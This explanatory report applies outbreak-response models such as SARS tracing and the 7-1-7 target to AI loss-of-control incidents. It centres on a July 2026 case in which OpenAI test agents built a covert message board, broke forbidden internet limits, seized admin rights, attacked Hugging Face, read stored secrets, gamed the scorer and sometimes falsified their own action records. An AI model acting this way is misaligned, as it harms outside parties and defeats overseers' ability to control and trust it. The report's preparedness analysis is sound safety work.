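# Outbreak-response models applied to AI loss-of-control incidents

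## What outbreak response does and what AI loss of control means

When a disease begins to spread, health services watch for early signals, confirm cases, trace people who may have been infected, isolate those who are infectious, warn other countries, and keep looking for cases until transmission has stopped. An AI loss-of-control incident, in which a system acts beyond its operators' control, requires a similar response. People have to notice the incident, confirm that it is real, work out what the system has reached, stop it, and decide when the emergency is over. How far outbreak response can serve as a model depends on what each medical step needs in order to work. The SARS epidemic of 2003 is a useful example because health services stopped it using little besides these measures.

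### SARS from first signal to stand-down

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. Doctors had no vaccine and no treatment. *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), published by the World Health Organization (WHO) during the epidemic, gives the early chronology. The first known case occurred in Guangdong province on 16 November. WHO received its first official report of an outbreak there on 11 February 2003, when there were already 305 cases and five deaths. Some of the earliest hints had come from a Health Canada search system that scanned more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for rumours of disease. It gathered over 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 deserved a closer look. Epidemiologists call this continuous collection and sifting of information "surveillance".

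On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill, and infected at least a dozen guests and visitors. The disease spread from there to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. In Hanoi a hospital asked Carlo Urbani, a WHO official, for help with several cases of unusual pneumonia, and on 28 February he notified WHO's regional office. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Three days later, with reports of more than 150 cases, it issued an emergency travel advisory. WHO still did not know the cause, but it acted because hospital staff were falling gravely ill, drugs were not helping, and the disease seemed to have left Asia.

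To count SARS cases, doctors needed a case definition, a set of written criteria for sorting reports into suspected, probable and, once a test exists, confirmed cases. *Outbreak of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the definition WHO used. A suspected case had a fever above 38°C, a respiratory symptom such as a cough, and, within ten days of falling ill, either close contact with a SARS patient or travel to an affected area. A probable case usually also showed pneumonia on a chest X-ray. CDC warned that these broad criteria might be including other illnesses. Investigators could still dismiss false alarms, and WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* records two, an airline passenger and a crew member who turned out not to have SARS.

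Contact tracing ran in both directions. Working backwards from an outbreak in a Hong Kong hospital, epidemiologists found seven people with SARS who had stayed in or visited the same hotel. By 25 March CDC counted 13 patients who had stayed there, and could link them to 59 cases in Hanoi and 70 in Singapore. Working forwards, WHO caught a Singaporean doctor in mid-journey. He had told a colleague by telephone about his symptoms before boarding a flight in New York, the colleague told the health authorities, WHO identified the flight, and officials took him and two relatives off the plane at a stopover in Frankfurt. Hospital staff isolated all three at once, and Germany saw no further spread from them. (Isolation, strictly, is for people who are ill. Quarantine is for people who have been near a case and may or may not carry the infection.)

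WHO also had a rule for deciding when SARS transmission had stopped. It put the longest time between infection and symptoms at ten days, and considered a chain of transmission broken after twice that period, 20 days, without a new case. It applied the rule to Toronto in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) of 2 July, and three days later to Taiwan, which had the last known chain in the world. Even then, WHO kept investigating rumours of new cases, and it did not rule out a return of SARS in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) of 5 July.

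### What the steps depend on

Isolation and contact tracing don't control every disease, because they work only if people can tell who is sick. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) stresses the need for a clear and precise case definition. SARS began with common, unspecific symptoms, but many patients were soon in hospital, which made cases easier to identify. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that infections that stay mild are much harder to find.

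Tracers also need to know where to look. SARS investigators in March 2003 had not yet identified the virus, but they knew it was spreading through hospitals, households and air routes. Tracing does not always succeed. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* notes that tracing and quarantine worked against SARS and smallpox but not against the British foot-and-mouth epidemic.

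The timing of SARS transmission helped contact tracers. The amount of virus in a patient peaked five to ten days after symptoms began, and Fraser and colleagues knew of no confirmed transmission from anyone without symptoms. Doctors therefore had some days to isolate patients before they became most infectious. By contrast, a substantial share of COVID-19's spread comes from people without symptoms, and Thompson and colleagues give this as a key reason why COVID-19 still circulates and SARS does not.

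Outbreak response also requires people to come forward. The Frankfurt episode depended on one telephone call. Taiwan persuaded people to check for fever and report promptly to special clinics, which greatly shortened the time between first symptoms and isolation. A WHO team that wanted to visit Guangdong, however, had to wait until 2 April for permission. Thompson and colleagues add that stigma or losing income in quarantine can make people less willing to cooperate.

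Epidemiologists summarise much of this in a few numbers. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006), in *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS*, treat a value below 1 as a sign that an epidemic is under control, since each round of infections is then smaller than the one before. R0 is the value at the start, before anyone is immune or takes precautions. If R0 is 3, control measures have to prevent more than two of every three infections. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* emphasises that R0 depends on the structure of the community as well as on the germ.

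The generation time, Tg, is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person goes on to cause. Together with R0 it sets the pace of an outbreak in its early days:

doubling time ≈ ln 2 × Tg / (R0 − 1)

For SARS in Hong Kong, Fraser and colleagues cite estimates of R0 between 2 and 4, and *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 8.4 days as the accepted interval between successive SARS cases. At those values, cases would double every two to six days if nobody intervened. Fraser and colleagues also put θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them, below 11 per cent for SARS. Whether isolating the sick can be enough to control an outbreak depends largely on θ and R0.

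"Under control" can mean several things in an outbreak. Thompson and colleagues' examples are the end of all transmission within an area, an R below 1, and a number of severe cases that stays below a tolerable level.

### Epidemic equations in computer security

Computer scientists borrowed this mathematics early. In *Computers and epidemiology* (1993), Kephart, White and Chess of IBM combined the biological analogy with the pattern of contacts through which viruses spread. They found that even successful computer viruses spread far more slowly than the exponential rate some people had claimed. Another IBM paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), drew on incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below the epidemic threshold, the point at which R equals 1. Well-protected businesses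 had surprisingly few infected machines, which the paper suggests was because staff who found one infected computer checked its neighbours, a form of contact tracing.

Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine across a network, posed a harder problem. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a standard epidemic curve to Code Red, a worm that ran through the internet's web servers on 19 July 2001. Let *a* be the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, and K the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Then

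da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Growth is exponential at first and levels off as targets run out. Data from one site gave a K of about 1.8 per hour, which means infections doubled roughly every 23 minutes. When the worm became active again on 1 August with the same code, K was only about 0.7. The drop was consistent with administrators having repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime, which would slow the worm as partial vaccination slows a disease.

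Staniford and colleagues proposed a cyber "Center for Disease Control". It would identify outbreaks, analyse the code behind them, fight infections, anticipate new routes of spread, build detectors for those routes, and promote software that is harder to infect. They acknowledged that people still identified worms through informal mailing lists, which took hours at best, and that no institution had the authority to place sensors across the internet. They also warned that a worm designed for speed might infect its targets in tens of seconds, before any human could respond. Their equation treats K as a constant, which suits a program that repeats one method, but an AI system can switch methods.

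### Which events count as loss of control

WHO could write a SARS case definition within weeks, but AI researchers and legislators have been writing definitions of loss of control for several years, and these still differ on which events count.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, defines AI loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task. The definition covers such failures regardless of how hard it would be to restore oversight.

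The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition. It defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It separates these scenarios from the misbehaviour of present systems and leaves aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The series has changed its wording more than once. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described a society no longer able to meaningfully constrain some AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 wording is broader in one respect, because it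 includes events where a way to regain control is known but extremely costly.

Lawmakers have defined loss of control more broadly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collect a dozen or so such definitions. The broadest comes from a US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which on a literal reading covers any system that departs from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended. The definitions therefore differ widely in which events they cover.

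| Event | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | RAND: Somani and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot sends a user threats that nobody intended | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| An agent gets into outsiders' computers and its developer stops it within days | Counts | Counts if the result could have been catastrophic | Does not count |
| A copy of a model keeps running on machines that nobody can locate | Counts | Counts if the result could be catastrophic | Counts if regaining control would be extremely costly |
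| A society depends on AI too heavily to switch it off | Unclear | Arguable | Set aside as "passive" |

Stix and colleagues prefer to grade events by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

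The definition of loss of control determines when a response can start. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the narrow wording of the 2026 report, arguing that catastrophic events merit different treatment and urgency. That is reasonable for the measures the paper covers, which go as far as shutting down power supplies. But Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and the response to SARS depended on those steps. In the first hours of an incident, nobody can know how difficult or damaging it will be to regain control, just as Urbani could not know that a few patients in Hanoi were part of a worldwide epidemic.

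Stix and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that vague definitions will encourage people to raise false alarms. Medicine deals with this by using the category of a suspected case, which requires little evidence to start an investigation, while drastic action requires more. For response planning, it therefore makes sense to define a loss-of-control incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot, for a time, direct or stop it.

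### Where the model is running

A definition that broad covers very different emergencies. Responders' options depend first on whose computers the model is running on.

The loss-of-control incident most like a contagious disease is an escaped copy of a model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Once a copy runs on machines outside the developer's control, the developer cannot switch it off, and responders have to find the hardware and persuade or compel its owner to act. If the copy can set up further copies, R is how many it sets up, and the generation time is how soon it does so. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what appeared to be its own weights to a new server. In February 2026, however, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably complete key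 steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Some of its test results came from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were ageing models by then, so the judgement is a poor guide to what later models can do.

An openly released model can spread without escaping, because its developer has published the weights and anyone may download, alter and run them. Somani and colleagues note that people can use and modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems hard to detect. If one operator's agent misbehaves, that operator can stop it if they notice and are willing. If the fault lies in the model itself, the contacts to trace are everyone who ever downloaded it, and no recall will reach them all. The realistic goal is then the most modest one that Thompson and colleagues describe, which is to keep the harm at a tolerable level, as many countries now do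 with COVID-19.

Remote action is the least like contagion. The AI system acts on outside computers while the model still runs on its developer's machines. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A food-borne outbreak is a closer comparison than SARS because it has one source, and closing that source stops new cases but does nothing for people who have already eaten. The developer can likewise halt the model, but someone must still find out which outside systems it entered and what it changed or left there. If it left a working copy of its own weights, halting the original will not end the incident.

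## How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was found and stopped

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it left out some of the safeguards it builds into its public products. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be highly persistent. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

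Some of the tasks probably had no solution. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. When agents began to discuss their tasks with one another, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI traces the first odd behaviour to 20 April, when agents wrote a stray file to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking for a file that its task required. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

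A month later, on 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised a formal alarm about scanning activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They had identified the source correctly but did not yet know that agents had taken administrator rights over the Artifactory server the day before.

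The agents' traffic grew until the server failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. By 6 July they had cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they knew about and started a rebuilt server, which also erased the message board. One OpenAI team had seen the board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had described it, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response did not realise that it existed or what the communication between agents meant. The clean-up therefore dealt with the compromised server but not with the agents' behaviour.

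OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent was on the internet again, and by the end of that day the agents had a new message board.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

On 9 July agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their base. The next day they found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left publicly exposed. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, they extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from access to a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

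The attack then faded, at first without any known response. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed these runs, but they do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, while OpenAI, whose computers were running the agents, still did not know about the attack.

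Hugging Face first made the incident public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and had informed law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but not which model the system used. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

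Agents had again been targeting OpenAI's research systems since 13 July, and at 12:03 UTC on 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had broken out of a container onto the underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. One of them had also solved the task OpenAI had actually set, at 17:34.

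On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Its evidence also included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Epidemiologists connected SARS cases in 2003 in a similar way, by finding that patients had a Hong Kong hotel in common. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The discovery depended a good deal on luck, because the alert that led to it was about a different attack.

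OpenAI took longer to shut down the research model, even though the model ran on machines that OpenAI controlled. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut most of the network access of its research workloads. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model's family and locking away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down a little-used version that staff had missed.

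### How large the incident was, and how far outsiders could check

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files. They also estimate that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers, the last on the afternoon of 13 July.

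These figures look like an epidemic curve, with a steep rise to a peak on 11 July and a fall over the next two days, but they are not suitable for estimating a reproduction number. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. The big increases came later, when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July and many of these also found the board. The agents were not copying themselves, but participation in the attack did spread from one to another. It rose rapidly from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent once one of them had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's machines. A few agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and did not take part.

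In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues give a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed a scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on 9 July and passed.

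The outside investigators had considerable access for a company's internal incident, but OpenAI set the limits. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not query the research model, and they had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators write that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their drafting decisions.

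There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, although every instance they found was a small and obvious test.

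The main counts seem fairly secure. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. There is much less outside evidence on how OpenAI noticed and responded to the incident. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the activity after 13 July or the quality of OpenAI's response, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. Hugging Face can confirm its own part and the exchange of 20 July. OpenAI is the only source for the decision of 27 June, though a company has little reason to invent a mistake of that kind.

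### The 7-1-7 target

Health services have a standard way to time a response like this one. Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the early response. About a quarter of the world's countries use the target or are preparing to.

The 7-1-7 target is based partly on data from past outbreaks. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019, which found a median of eight days to detection and three to notification. The target's developers compared such figures with the incubation periods of diseases that tend to cause epidemics. In a separate review of 41 events, 54 per cent met the target for detection, 71 per cent for notification and 49 per cent for response. Health services use the target mostly to find out where they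 lose time, and a response that misses it can still be an improvement. Uganda took ten days to detect an Ebola outbreak in 2025 and one more to begin responding. Global Health NOW (2026) presents this as progress, because earlier outbreaks had exposed delays in testing and missed cases.

To measure anything this way, investigators have to fix the dates, and the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) sets out how:

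- An outbreak of a disease that is not normally present emerges on the day the first linked patient falls ill. Investigators move that date back if they find earlier cases.
- Detection is the day on which anyone first records the event, in any system. A suspicion is enough, and laboratory confirmation comes later.
- Notification is the day the news reaches an authority that is responsible for acting on it.
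- The early response is complete when the last of seven actions has a date: investigating, assessing the risk, confirming the cause, treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities, protecting the wider community, informing the public and setting up coordination. For most of these it is enough to have begun.

### The incident measured against 7-1-7

No rule says when an AI agent "falls ill", and the result for detection depends heavily on the answer.

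| Start of the incident | First detection | Days | Within seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first note on the message board | About 26 May: an OpenAI team notices | 14 | No |
| 26 May: agents reach the internet | About 26 May: the same team | 0 | Yes |
| 26 June: agents take over the server | 27 June: OpenAI's first alert | 1 | Yes |
| 8 July: agents regain internet access | By 13 July: Hugging Face | 5 at most | Yes |
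| 8 July: agents regain internet access | 19 July: OpenAI's second alert | 11 | No |
| 11 July: agents compromise Hugging Face | 19 July: OpenAI's second alert | 8 | No |

Detection time is most obviously counted from 8 July to the alert of 19 July. By that count, OpenAI took 11 days, four more than the target allows, and the lesson would be that it needed better monitoring. There is a case for counting this way, because the July agents were new runs on a rebuilt server and the old message board was gone.

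But OpenAI also reports that the research model had been in training while the earlier board and the earlier internet access existed. An epidemiologist who found such a link between two clusters of patients would want to treat them as one outbreak. The 7-1-7 definition of detection also supports this reading, since it requires only a recorded suspicion and OpenAI's responders had opened an investigation on 27 June. On this reading, OpenAI detected the takeover of its server within a day, but let 22 days pass between that alert and the one that made it stop the test. Monitoring had worked, and the delay came after someone decided that the run could continue.

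The second reading seems better, and the notification figures support it. The nearest equivalent to a health authority here is whoever at OpenAI had the power to stop the agents. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage of 5 July, 40 days later, did not know about it. The target for notification is one day. On 27 June the news did reach people who could have acted, or at least advised others to, but they judged it not serious enough. By contrast, OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and it has since been rewriting its rules for escalating such signals.

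The response that began on 19 July did well against the target as worded. By 21 July OpenAI had started an investigation, identified the cause, begun removing the agents' access and told the public, so it had arguably started all seven actions. If the response counts as complete only once the last version of the research model was off, it took until 29 July, ten days after the alert and outside the target.

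Seven days is far too long to detect this kind of incident. If OpenAI had noticed on 15 July that its agents were on the internet, it would have met the detection target, even though Hugging Face had removed them two days earlier. The 7-1-7 Alliance recommends its targets only for infectious diseases, and incubation periods don't apply to agents that can take over several groups of machines in half a day. An AI version of the target would have to be set in hours or less. Dating each step and looking for the longest gap is still useful, because in this incident it points to a decision made on 27 June, whereas counting from 8 July suggests that the problem was a slow alarm.

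### A case of remote action

The incident is good evidence that agents can attack another company remotely, in pursuit of a test score and without anyone telling them to, and that the victim may notice before the developer does. The agents left small programs on Hugging Face's machines to carry out their commands, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, a student's program that spread across the early internet in 1988. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he asked what the difference was, since the worm had also been an experiment that escaped from a lab. There may be no difference in who was to blame, but there is a large one for responders. Stopping the original worm would not have stopped its copies, whereas OpenAI's technical report lists stolen credentials,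 private data and source code, but no copied model weights.

The incident therefore provides very little evidence about an escaped copy. These agents were not trying to stay out of their developer's reach. Investigators found deception aimed at the automated scorer but little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers, and a system trying to keep running might have hidden from both. The closest thing to a search for copies was OpenAI's search for versions of its research model. OpenAI took ten days to find the last one, even with full access to every machine and no resistance.

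## Plans, triggers and exercises before an incident

On 27 June 2026, while the agents were still running, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether what they had found was serious enough to stop an evaluation, and they decided it wasn't. An emergency plan lets people make as many of these decisions as possible before an incident. It has to specify who can declare an emergency and on what evidence, who may stop which system, and who practises the response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* lists two of the further questions that arise when an incident crosses borders: who decides that it has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages are flooding their feeds.

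The escalation trigger is the part of a plan that would have mattered most on 27 June. It is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to start an emergency response. Several proposals for AI emergencies call for triggers but differ on who should act and on what kind of evidence.

### Who should prepare, and for what

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. It draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its own AI research, which speeds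 up about tenfold. Tests suggest the model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety teams fear it will soon be able to escape the research environment. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Many of the paper's ten recommendations would help such employees reach the government, or help the government gather information itself. Under these, the government would regularly interview developers' staff, run a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place resident inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do in power stations. A new preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The White House already had an office that did similar work for pandemics. Wasil and colleagues also want regular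 drills and written plans for particular scenarios. They suggest that the plans include "red lines" or triggers, but leave it to the planners to choose them.

A year later Somani and colleagues found that nobody had done so. Developers' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to a loss-of-control incident. They assign more of the work to developers, who should write escalation protocols, practise them, and prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system. Speed matters because containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

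The events of 2026 support this emphasis on developers, at least for the first hours, because only OpenAI could stop its agents at the source. A government hotline would have made no difference, since the responders of 27 June already had colleagues they could tell and did not think the matter was urgent. A resident inspector might have helped, but only by recognising the danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

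Stix and colleagues focus on an earlier stage. They think researchers understand too little about which abilities or tendencies of a model lead to loss of control, so operators should instead limit what surrounds the model: its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what a system is used for and the environment it runs in. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are what it has authority to do with them. An operator should ask whether the task needs each affordance, work through every action that the affordance makes possible, and cut permissions to the minimum.

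OpenAI's package server shows what such a review could and could not have achieved. The server was an affordance for which OpenAI had given many research agents the same credentials. In May, agents used those credentials to build their message board, without exploiting any weakness. Someone who listed every action the server allowed might well have noticed that agents could leave files for one another. But the agents later reached the internet through flaws that nobody had known about, which no list would have included. Stix and colleagues accept that malfunctions will still happen occasionally, and also want emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect.

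China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025. Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) proposes a way to fill in the first two phases for the most capable models. Regulators would require each developer to announce how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities, which results will trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. The paper compares this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

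Its trigger is therefore a test result, which can come before an emergency begins. A Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer may have to restrict further development or release. For the later phases, a national standards committee has issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

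Capability tests have two drawbacks as triggers. First, a model may behave differently in a test than in use, as Somani and colleagues point out. Second, the July incident began in a capability test, so a plan that relies on such tests also has to cover incidents that start during them.

*Preparing for AI Emergencies* (Whittaker) summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, which found that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, considers international coordination on AI nearly impossible at present but expects that a crisis may make it possible. It wants governments to draft treaties and agreements now and keep them in reserve, so that leaders do not have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis.

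### Harm or warning signs

Most law on AI incidents applies only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined two of the main laws in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Under SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, the removal of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues found only one provision in the two laws that applies fully without harm, a Californian clause about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. These laws govern when a company must report, not when it must act, but a company that used their definitions in its own emergency plan would delay its response in the same way.

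A trigger based on harm rarely causes a false alarm, but the harm may happen where the developer cannot see it. In July 2026, a week passed before anyone connected Hugging Face's evidence of harm to OpenAI's agents.

Public health has a precedent for acting earlier. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar short list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control. They argue that a trigger can come before harm if there is little time to intervene, if severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and if nobody can see both the cause and the result.

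The July incident clearly meets the first and last of these conditions. It is harder to argue that it meets the middle one, because few people on 27 June would have predicted severe, irreversible harm from agents trying to pass a test. A company that required all three would probably have let the run continue. The middle condition seems too strict for stopping an evaluation, which does little harm and is easy to undo. It makes more sense for measures that disrupt other people's lives or businesses.

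Gomez and colleagues put their list into a framework of eight criteria and tried it on ten incidents. The framework classed five as "escalate", meaning that they needed international coordination, two as "alert" and three as "discard". The one loss-of-control case, about an autonomous agent, was an "alert". In one of the discarded cases, people had failed to pass on a credible warning. Discarding it may be right when deciding whether other countries need to get involved, but a company's own plan has to catch this kind of failure. Because the test used only incidents and variations on them, it can show what the criteria miss but not how often they would raise a false alarm during ordinary work.

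### Which signs would have started a response

We can test different triggers on the July incident using OpenAI's dated record of events. The third column shows the number of days until agents compromised Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Trigger | When the condition first held | Days before 11 July | Likely false starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a file it has no reason to write | 20 April | 82 | Very many |
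| Agents on separate tasks exchange messages | 12 May (staff noticed about 26 May) | 60 (46) | Few |
| An agent reaches the internet when its run forbids it | 26 May | 46 | Few, if permissions are on record |
| A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | 27 June | 14 | Many, until someone traces the source |
| An agent takes administrator rights | 26 June (staff found out on 5 July) | 15 (6) | Almost none |
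| The developer confirms harm to another company | 20 July | 9 days too late | Almost none |

The last column is a rough judgement, because there are no public counts of how often these signs appear in runs that don't lead to an incident. OpenAI's search of its training records after the incident provides some indirect evidence. It found only rare cases of agents working together without communication tools, but attempts to find hidden files or inspect network settings became more frequent over the course of a training run. A rule that stopped a run at every such attempt would stop a great many runs. Unauthorised messages between agents are a much better trigger, and going by the dates above, they would have given OpenAI more than six weeks' warning.

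Forbidden internet access would have given the same warning, but detecting it requires a record of what access each run is allowed. OpenAI's rules differed between workloads, and some runs had legitimate, limited access to the web. Without that record, a monitor will raise false alarms about permitted access.

How many false starts a company can afford depends on what a pause costs. Let C be the cost of one pause, L the loss that a timely pause prevents, and p the share of alerts that turn out to be real. Pausing at every alert is worth it if

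p × L > C, or p > C / L

On 26 August, more than five weeks after the alert that exposed the incident, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. If a pause loses one day of work and a missed incident loses 30 days of comparable work, pausing for every alert loses less work overall as long as more than one alert in 30 is real. The company could accept up to 29 false alarms for every real incident, even before counting any harm to outsiders.

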